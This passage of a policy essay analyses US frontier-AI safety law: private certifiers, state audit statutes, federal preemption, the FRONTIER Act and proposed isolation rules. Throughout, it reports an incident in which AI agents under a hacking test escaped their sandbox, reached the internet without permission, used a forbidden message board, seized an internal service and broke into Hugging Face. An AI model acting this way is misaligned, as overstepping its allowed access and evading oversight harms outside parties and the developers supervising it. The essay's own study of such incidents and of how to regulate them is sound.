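Suppose a lenient certifier would save a developer $3 million a year, and losing protection would expose the developer to $100 million in claims. If the certifier has a 5% chance of losing its licence each year, the expected loss is $5 million and the developer should choose a stricter certifier. But if four of the five frontier developers use the lenient one, revoking its licence would strip protection from most of the industry at once, so the commission might hesitate. If developers expect this and put the chance at 1%, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the lenient certifier is the better choice.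 Ball's penalty works best when clients are spread among several certifiers, so a limit on each certifier's market share would help. The statute would also need to specify whether developers lose protection for harm that has already happened, because revocation is a much smaller threat if they don't.

The bargain also depends on how much developers fear lawsuits. A developer that expects to pay for only a quarter of the losses from fraud its model enables won't spend more than that amount on certification. Developers would therefore be least willing to pay for certification against the harms that courts already deter poorly.

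Victims would give up more than developers would. A family injured by a criminal who used a certified model could sue only the criminal, who may be abroad or have no money. Ball offers some softer versions, including one that ends protection above a threshold such as $500 million in property damage. Another would replace full protection with a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a family would need evidence to overcome.

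Ball expects many of the experts at private bodies to come from the AI industry, and suggests requiring them to sell their shares, capping their proportion of the staff and keeping recent industry employees off the boards. These measures would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because someone who has sold her shares in a developer may still hope to work there again.

### What Illinois, California and the White House adopted

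Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The main addition is that a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

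Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and regulates their conduct. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The White House accord of 29 September, between President Trump and Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, is less binding than either law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

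| | Must a developer have an audit? | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is a large frontier developer | The developer | The developer, as the auditor's client | The act sets rules for reporting and publishing results |
| California SB 813 | No | Whoever commissions the assessment | The assessed company may pay, at market rates | No rule for individual results; the state receives yearly reports on auditors' methods |
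| California AB 1405 | No | Whoever commissions the audit, from the state register | The audited company may pay | The audited company |
| White House accord | The signatories promised one, with no legal duty | The company | No provision | A committee of the company's own board |

None of the four lets the state choose the auditor. Illinois at least requires developers to have one, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill as including rules on auditors' access and on publication. But the audit checks compliance with a statute that, like California's, leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks. An auditor can report that a developer broke its promise to monitor test agents around the clock, but may have nothing to report if the developer never made that promise.

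SB 813 began much closer to Ball's proposal. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. An early version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers and given developers of certified models a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in suits over injury or property damage. Legislators removed the presumption. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Injured people therefore keep their claims, but developers have much less reason to volunteer for audits.

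A developer might still hire an auditor to reassure customers or insurers, or to have audit results to show a jury. Developers that expect to pass are the most likely to do so. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called the bill a landmark in a California State Senate press release that also described its framework as voluntary.

The signed law also requires the agency to convene working groups to help shape the criteria for designation. These must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but the agency need consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations only "as appropriate". Rival engineers may catch each other's exaggerations, but they share an interest in criteria that all of them can meet cheaply. Auditors report yearly to the agency and the Legislature on their standards, methods and funding, and may redact these reports to protect trade secrets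 or security.

AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on independence. The signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to assess their own work or to take a case in which a financial interest would impair their judgement, though a reasonable fee from the client doesn't count as such an interest. People working on an audit can't negotiate for a job with the client until the audit ends. An earlier version would also have barred an auditor from working for a client for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule. Industry associations had opposed the bill in 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, but the change may also reflect how few people can audit a frontier model, since a year's ban could deter many of them from doing so.

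The register includes a way for individuals to report misconduct, and auditors can't retaliate against employees who use it. That protection matters because, under the law, the audit report goes only to the audited company, so an outsider who suspected a lenient audit would usually have nothing to examine. The report must list any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. That list would be very useful to a regulator or an injured family, but they would have to get the report from the company or through a court.

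The White House accord keeps the findings inside the company too. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories' four commitments: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee to receive the reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which in effect makes them a small standards body with no public comment stage and no outside members.

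Board oversight could still do some good. If such a system had already placed an auditor at OpenAI, its directors might have heard about the warning signs of June and July 2026 before the break-in at Hugging Face. But directors have a duty to the company, whose interests may differ from those of a stranger its agents could harm. The companies also concede in the accord that "it may make sense to codify" its steps, so legislators who want to make the audits compulsory can cite the accord in support.

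The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in 2013. Industrial plants there hired the private auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limits, and the plants reduced their emissions.

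A smokestack is easier to check than a safety case, because a second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the results. But a regulator can assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund however hard the measurement is. Illinois could charge each large developer a fee, assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. The state has until January 2028 to decide, and legislators would have to amend the part of SB 315 that lets developers hire their own auditors.

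## Federal or state rules: the fight over preemption

Illinois is due to begin its compulsory audits in 2028, but Congress could cancel them before then. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. Since 2025, members of Congress, President Trump and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have tried to use it against state AI laws.

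### Floors, ceilings and the cost of taking part

A federal floor sets a minimum and allows stricter state rules. A ceiling overrides state rules whether they are weaker or stricter. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a floor would override California's 15-day deadline but still allow a state to require reports within 24 hours. Under a ceiling, the deadline would be 72 hours in every state.

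The level of government also affects who can afford to take part. If ten states considered the same audit requirement and developers had an 80% chance of defeating it in each, their chance of defeating it in all ten would be only about 11%, assuming the outcomes were independent. A developer that offers one model nationwide would need the audit even if only one state required it. If Congress alone decided and the odds were the same, developers would have an 80% chance of avoiding the requirement and would pay for one campaign instead of ten.

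For public groups, the advantages are partly reversed. They need to win in only one important state, and a campaign there usually costs less than one in Washington. But a small nonprofit can't keep staff in ten capitals, so trade associations may have no opponent in many of them. A single contest in Congress lets scattered groups pool their money, and it gets more news coverage, which makes it easier for people to learn that a decision is coming. A group with strong allies in California would probably prefer state rules, while one with little support in any state might do better in Congress.

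If federal law sets only a floor, public groups can win a minimum from Congress and then ask states for stricter rules, so developers would have to fight at both levels. Developers therefore have much less reason to accept new federal duties in exchange for a floor than for a ceiling, which states could not exceed.

### Preemption without a federal safety rule

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws through a large budget bill. The moratorium would have restricted the states without setting any federal safety rule, leaving developers' own policies as the main rules for frontier models. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from the bill. That November, Trump urged House Republicans to try again through the annual defence bill or a separate one, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).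 Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the defence-bill attempt also failed.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main measures. The order told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

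An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. Congress has not passed a frontier safety law that could create such a conflict. The threat to withhold broadband money may be more effective, because legislators who need the money might weaken a bill that would have survived in court.

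Colorado's 2024 AI Act became the main test. It covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, not catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. Before any judge ruled, legislators replaced the act with a milder law based on notifying people, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

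The lawsuits may have helped cause this change, but Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and legislators had already postponed it once. The episode suggests that a federal challenge can strengthen a law's opponents inside a state even without a ruling, though it is not evidence that the task force would win in court.

On 1 July 2026, the FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. In the commission's view, a law like Colorado's original act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means a court finds that a state law conflicts with federal law, even though Congress never wrote a clause displacing state law. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only announces how an agency interprets the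 law, and since *Loper Bright*, judges don't have to accept that interpretation.

EPIC has a stake in state laws because it campaigns for privacy regulation. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation of technology, also told a panel in May that Congress ultimately has the authority to preempt state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

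### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to combine preemption with binding federal duties. They released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026 and later split it into separate bills. The part on frontier safety became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, cited the break-in in a press release from Trahan's office, arguing that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

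The table compares the text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with the June draft. Details of the draft come from Tech Times, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for larger developers |
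| Outside checks | A licensed auditor every six months | A yearly audit for large developers; very large ones also need a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |
| Federal overseer | CAISI, with $300 million over three years | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None |
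| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Those on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No expiry date |

Preemption became narrower but permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had run advertisements against the June draft in Trahan's home state, and its president called preemption a "generational mistake". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft to be the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

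Some critics softened after seven weeks of feedback. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, supported the July bill, and Trahan credited its "rigorous, good-faith feedback" in a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. ARI gave the new bill a mixed review in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Trahan had an interest in publicizing a former opponent's support, but the text did change in the direction the critics wanted. They influenced the bill by commenting before it was introduced, the stage that industry dominated in the study of air pollution rules.

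### Which developers the July bill covers

Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each frontier model it deploys. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need an independent verification organisation as well. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that roughly five companies are in this tier.

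The post welcomes the new tiers because the June draft would have let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any duties. The July bill only partly solves this. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue would still not count as a large developer. If it released nothing, it would have no deployment to report on, so its main duty would be to report incidents.

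The under secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training methods let someone build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

States would have trouble filling this gap, because the preemption clause protects far more companies than the bill regulates. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in the three subjects on anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. A small company whose model could help someone make a pathogen might not have to disclose anything about that risk under either federal or state frontier law.

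The word "new" is ambiguous too. It might mean only duties that states create after the bill becomes law, or any duty beyond those in federal law. The clause also stops states from enforcing such duties, which suggests that it covers existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets, but a judge would give more weight to the statute's wording than to a sponsor's summary.

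Oddly, the clause would preempt much of the mild legislation that states have passed but seems to leave room for harsher laws that they haven't passed. States could not require disclosure, audits or incident reports. They could probably still impose a duty of reasonable care like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, since it is none of these, though developers would very likely challenge it. The bill also preserves laws that apply to businesses generally, which should protect California's unfair competition suit against OpenAI.

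### Where the federal bill is stricter

Unlike California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI might therefore have had to report its agents' takeover of an internal service before the break-in at Hugging Face, if the model was above the threshold. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI might have argued that the takeover didn't qualify.

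The licensed federal verifier would also have a harder job than an auditor in Illinois, who checks a developer's compliance. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The developer would still hire the verifier, but the under secretary would receive each report when the developer did, and the public would get a redacted version within 30 days.

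A private organisation would therefore decide, for example, how much better medicine would have to become to justify a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Scherer thought such judgements about values belonged to legislators. The under secretary could set minimum requirements for the assessment and revoke a careless verifier's licence. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.

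Unlike any of the three state laws, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days. Later orders could last 90 days each, and every renewal would require a new finding. Developers could ask for a hearing and, after a final order, go to court. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same ground by other means.

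States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could seek penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. But a federal suit over the same violation would block or pause a state's suit. A federal attorney general who sympathised with a developer could sue, settle for a small sum and perhaps prevent a state from winning a larger one.

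The bill no longer includes whistleblower protection. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this as odd, because the bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but a developer could fire an employee who did so. State whistleblower laws might help, since they fall outside the three subjects on which the bill preempts state law.

### The November revisions

On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill. The bill would preempt weaker state laws "to create a federal floor" and preserve more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revision would also broaden incident reporting, and it would add disclosure and audit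 duties for developers that let AI do most of the work of creating its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

It may be hard to tell which of two laws is "more protective." Suppose a state assigned auditors itself and required one audit a year, while federal law let developers choose their verifiers but required a report every six months. The state's auditors would be more independent, but the federal verifiers would report more often. A federal statute could avoid the problem by letting states add duties that a developer can meet alongside the federal ones, so both checks would apply. Otherwise, courts would have to rank the laws, and a developer could delay a state rule by suing over the comparison.

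Two other House proposals could compete with Trahan's. In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Trahan's revision, by contrast, will have no Republican author if Obernolte stays out. Neither their outline nor Trahan's has the precise statutory language that settled many questions in the July bill. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would also set a floor, and he has said he would reject a ceiling.

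All of these proposals may have to be reintroduced, because bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January expire. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

The next Congress may not enact a floor either. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. They will also be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a floor would probably need Trump's signature. His administration has spent a year trying to displace state laws. Industry could offer him support for a bill with a ceiling, but Democrats could block it.

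### The case for one national rule

Companies and their allies say that differing state laws will burden developers and help foreign competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA represents technology companies, which would benefit from preemption. About $561 billion of the estimate is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist attributes to faster AI adoption. The estimate is mainly a forecast of economic growth based on CCIA's own assumptions, and it provides little information about what developers would spend on compliance.

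CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. These totals cover state AI legislation in general, including bills on subjects such as deepfakes, workplace surveillance and privacy. Trahan's office named only three state frontier safety laws as targets, and their definitions and thresholds are very similar.

Laws can also differ without conflicting. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour limit also meets California's usual 15-day deadline. Two laws would conflict if, for example, one state required a developer to publish a document that another required it to keep secret.

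Duplicate work could still become expensive. If 15 states each required a separate $2 million annual audit, a developer would pay $30 million a year. That is 0.6% of a company's revenue if it brings in $5 billion a year, but 60% if it brings in $50 million. States could reduce the cost by accepting one another's audits, although they would have to agree on what counts as an adequate audit. Andy Jung of the policy group TechFreedom, speaking on the same panel as Chilson, warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because state laws differ.

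National security is a stronger reason for federal involvement. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Representative Josh Gottheimer's argument that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine certain models before release, normally for up to 30 days. California can't easily test whether a model reveals classified knowledge about weapons. That is a reason for federal review, but not for barring Illinois from also requiring an audit.

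The best argument for a federal ceiling may be that state legislators don't answer to everyone their rules affect. When California regulates a developer, people in Ohio may lose access to a useful model or gain protection from a dangerous one, but they can't vote for California's legislators. California also collects taxes from the AI industry, which could make its legislators too lenient. A state with no frontier developer might be too strict, because most of the burden would fall on people elsewhere. Members of Congress together answer to voters in every state, so they have more reason to consider all of these effects.

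### The case for state authority

Defenders of state laws say that states can try different rules and others can learn from the results. The federal proposals borrow heavily from the states. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites analysts at the law firm DLA Piper who found that the June draft appeared to draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws. But Congress has so far borrowed the wording of these laws without learning from their results. Illinois won't have completed any compulsory audits before 2028. If Congress enacted a ceiling on state rules now, it would end the experiment before anyone could compare Illinois's auditors with federal verifiers.

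The evidence that states act when Congress stalls is better. Three states had enacted frontier safety laws by July 2026, while Congress had enacted none. Saxena reported in September that 11 bills from the June package had cleared a House committee but none had reached the floor. Obernolte himself called the process "frustratingly slow". The midterms may widen the gap between state and federal action. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, and many candidates had promised action on issues such as data centres and digital surveillance.

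Support for state authority crosses party lines. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Public demand for rules is broad too. Hendrix cites a 2026 survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, though the result doesn't show whether people would prefer federal or state rules.

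State authority also limits the damage from a drafting mistake in federal law. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran after the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a dangerous system. But it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began during a structured test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it. If Congress made a similar mistake in a law that barred stricter state rules, no state could fill the gap until Congress corrected it.

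The same reasoning applies to regulatory capture. Under the July bill, a single under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the verifiers. Developers would have a strong incentive to concentrate their lobbyists and former employees on that office. If the office became too friendly to developers, New York or Illinois could keep a stricter rule under a federal floor, but under a federal ceiling the public would have to rely on Congress or the courts to correct it.

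## Dividing one rule among several institutions

A federal floor divides power over AI safety between Washington and the states. Legislators can also divide a single safety rule by having different institutions write or carry out its parts. Those parts are a goal, a threshold that determines who must comply, a test method, a way to verify compliance, and a remedy when a developer breaks the rule or causes harm.

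### Five parts of an isolation rule

A rule could require developers to test agents with hacking ability in isolation from the live internet, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in. The table compares the four institutions on each part of such a rule.

| Part | Participation costs | Information costs | Likely bias | Best placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: how much risk of escape to accept | Lowest in a legislature, where one public vote can settle it. Agencies and committees take longer to follow, and a court hears only the parties | Fairly low for all four, because the question is largely about values | Agencies and standards bodies hear mostly from developers. Legislators and juries may overreact after an accident | Legislature |
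| Threshold: which models and tests the rule covers | High at an agency that often revises the rule, but each change in a statute needs a new campaign | An agency or standards body can study new models. Legislators have to guess years ahead, and a court usually learns of a model after harm | Developers near the threshold have a large stake in escaping it, and their engineers may sit on the standards body | Agency, within limits in the statute |
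| Test method: how to show that isolation works | Highest in a standards body, which needs years of an expert's time | Lowest in a standards body, whose members build such systems. Highest for legislators and judges | A standards body may prefer tests that its members can pass cheaply | Standards body to draft, agency to approve |
| Verification: whether a developer complied | Outsiders can rarely join an inspection. A lawsuit can open the records, but at great cost | Lowest for an agency with access to the developer's premises. Legislators and standards bodies rarely inspect, and a court looks afterwards | Agency examiners may come to share developers' views, and private auditors want to keep clients | Agency, or auditors it assigns |
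| Remedy: what happens after a failure | Court is worthwhile for a victim with a large loss, but not for many people with small ones | A court can establish what happened in one case. An agency can learn sooner that a test is going wrong | Developers can lobby legislators for low penalties and agencies for leniency. A standards body has no remedy to offer | Agency to stop a test, court to compensate victims |

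Legislators should set the rule's goal because doing so involves a choice between values. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion article, calls for both isolated environments and tests that resemble real use. These aims can conflict, because an agent may behave differently on an imitation of the internet. People can have a view on how much realism to give up for safety without knowing anything about sandboxes.

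The same article would set the threshold by what an agent is authorized to do, such as run code or spend money. Authority is easier to check than intelligence. But OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission, so a threshold based only on permissions might have placed them too low. A threshold based on hacking ability is hard to apply because a developer can't know whether an agent can hack before testing it. An agency could solve this by presuming that any model above a certain size can hack, until isolated tests show otherwise.

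Test methods have to change too often to go in a statute. In September 2026 the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois safety laws conceded that AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact that third parties would verify, though not as a substitute for legislation.

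But the choice of test method can change the goal without a vote. Suppose a sandbox passes if hired attackers fail to get out of it, and they have a 10% chance of succeeding each day. The sandbox would pass a two-day test 81% of the time and a 30-day test only 4% of the time. Engineers can design the attack, but an agency should decide how long it lasts. Someone also has to make the test compulsory. The White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking powers in August, but it is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

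Verification can't rest with the developer alone. Axios reports that about a month before the alert of 27 June, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. An outside examiner who knew this might have judged the later alert differently. Federal officials know little about what happens inside developers' laboratories. Representative George Whitesides, who wants CAISI to track how far AI systems build their own successors, said Washington was "flying blind" on the subject. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that even under his bill, federal evaluations would be voluntary for developers.

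A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would supply a remedy. It would make developers liable if they lacked "reasonable safeguards" and knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. That would be easier to prove than the knowledge that LASST has to show in its suit against OpenAI. A company that switches off a model's safeguards to measure its hacking skills would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know the model could hack.

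### Scherer's certification scheme

Scherer proposed a statute that would divide the work among the legislature, a new agency and the courts. Its purpose would be to ensure that AI is safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. The agency would define AI, but the legislature would have to approve the definition because it would determine how far the agency's power reached. The agency would also write safety standards and certify systems that met them.

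Certification would be voluntary. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while anyone who developed, sold or operated an uncertified one would face strict liability. That liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full loss from any company in the chain. Distributors would therefore have good reason to ask whether a system was certified.

Scherer anticipated something close to the isolation rule. A developer needs to test a system before it can apply for certification, so he would exempt such tests from strict liability if they followed the agency's rules, which might bar testing on networked computers. Under his proposal, Hugging Face would not have needed to prove that OpenAI was negligent if the test sandbox had broken those rules, but it presumably would have if the agents had escaped from a sandbox that followed them. The agency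 could tighten the rules at once and take public comments afterwards.

After testing its system, the developer would give the agency its source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. It could certify a system for some uses and not others. Courts would decide whether the system that caused harm was still the certified version, which could often be disputed when developers keep retraining their models. Whenever a victim won a negligence suit over a certified design, the agency would have to publish a report like those that follow plane crashes, which would help it find its own mistakes.

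The scheme depends on developers fearing strict liability, so it is weaker against catastrophes. The developer in the earlier example is worth $20 billion and might cause a $100 billion accident. Strict liability would cost it an expected $20 million a year. If victims of a certified system could prove negligence half the time, certification would save the developer $10 million a year. It would not spend $50 million on a precaution to get certified, unless certification also saved it a lot on smaller accidents.

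Scherer would have the agency run a fund to compensate victims of certified systems if every responsible company were insolvent. In this example, the fund would need $80 billion to cover the rest of the loss. Victims of uncertified systems could not claim from it. He designed the scheme to avoid giving an agency the power to ban products, but acknowledged that something closer to drug approval might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

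### The ARI blueprint

ARI, the advocacy group that criticised the June preemption draft, published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. The plan would make compliance compulsory for any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A regulator would review the computing threshold at fixed intervals and eventually replace it with one based on capabilities.

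Each developer would still write its own safety framework, but the framework would have to meet federal minimum standards. The regulator would base these standards on industry practice, government analysis and independent research. The statute would list kinds of risk, including offensive hacking and loss of control, and the regulator could add to the list but not remove anything from it. The duties would cover models that a developer uses only internally, so a minimum standard could require two barriers around any hacking test. Later standards could change the technique but not reduce the margin of safety.

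ARI separates verifying that a developer follows its framework from verifying that the framework is good enough. Private organisations could eventually do some of the first kind of verification, but the government would never delegate the second. For example, an auditor might find that a developer had put in place the one barrier it promised, while a federal examiner might find that one barrier was too few.

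At first, government examiners would do all the checking. Once there were enough qualified private verifiers for a given risk, the developer would also hire one of them. In the final phase, each developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, while still doing some of the examinations itself. Developers would pay through a fund that the regulator controlled. Anthropic's rival draft bill would let them pay evaluators directly if the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

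ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer. With only five developers, a verifier that worked solely for them would get at least 20% of its revenue from one of them, so the cap would have to be fairly loose. ARI concedes that a healthy verification market may never emerge. The blueprint doesn't depend on one, but it does need Congress to pay for skilled examiners, and CAISI's $10 million budget is not an encouraging precedent.

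If an imminent danger arose that the standards did not yet address, senior officials could order a developer to stop. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An order on 27 June would have lasted until 30 June, and a message board that agents were not supposed to use might not have been enough evidence for a judge to extend it. Frameworks would also have to set conditions for stopping, and ARI suggests that work should halt while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. This power would probably have been more useful in June. But it could let an examiner stop a safe project just by disagreeing with the developer, so the statute would need a deadline for resolving disputes.

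Compliance would not protect developers from lawsuits, and states could set stricter rules. The whole regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which is a long time to wait to correct a badly designed agency. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objecting to a proposal to preempt state laws for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The expiry date would also help developers that wanted to end federal oversight, since they would only have to block renewal, perhaps when the public had stopped paying attention. State safety laws would limit the damage if the regime expired. Under the blueprint, federal compliance would satisfy equivalent state duties without repealing them, so those duties could apply again.

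### How the links fail

A rule can fail even when each institution does its part reasonably well. Suppose developers' engineers write a standard that requires one barrier around hacking agents. A second barrier would cost each developer $5 million a year and prevent $20 million in expected harm. A court free to judge for itself might find a developer careless for leaving it out, as Learned Hand found that careful tug owners would have carried radios. But if legislators have told courts to treat compliance with the standard as reasonable care, the developer wins and has no reason to add the second barrier. The European presumption of conformity and Ball's proposal for certified developers carry versions of this risk.

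ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* rejects such protection and says that those who gain from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them, though their expertise should inform the rules. Scherer's scheme is a compromise, because a certified developer would no longer face strict liability but could still be held liable for negligence. Some protection may be worth offering in a voluntary scheme, since developers would otherwise have little reason to join, but it is harder to justify when compliance is compulsory.

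A vague statute causes a different failure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. If Congress passed a bare duty of care, the public might think it had won, while developers kept arguing in agency meetings and standards committees over whether they needed one barrier or two. Scherer quotes the legal scholar James Freedman, who wrote that giving an issue to an agency "merely changes the forum" and not the nature of the issue.

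Legislators may have good reason to leave details open, but they can set a strict default that applies until someone fills them in. In 1984, Congress banned putting untreated hazardous waste in the ground unless the EPA set treatment standards by certain dates. An AI statute could likewise ban hacking tests on any machine with a route to the internet until an agency approved a better rule. Developers would then want the agency to act quickly, whereas under a bare duty of care they might benefit from delay.

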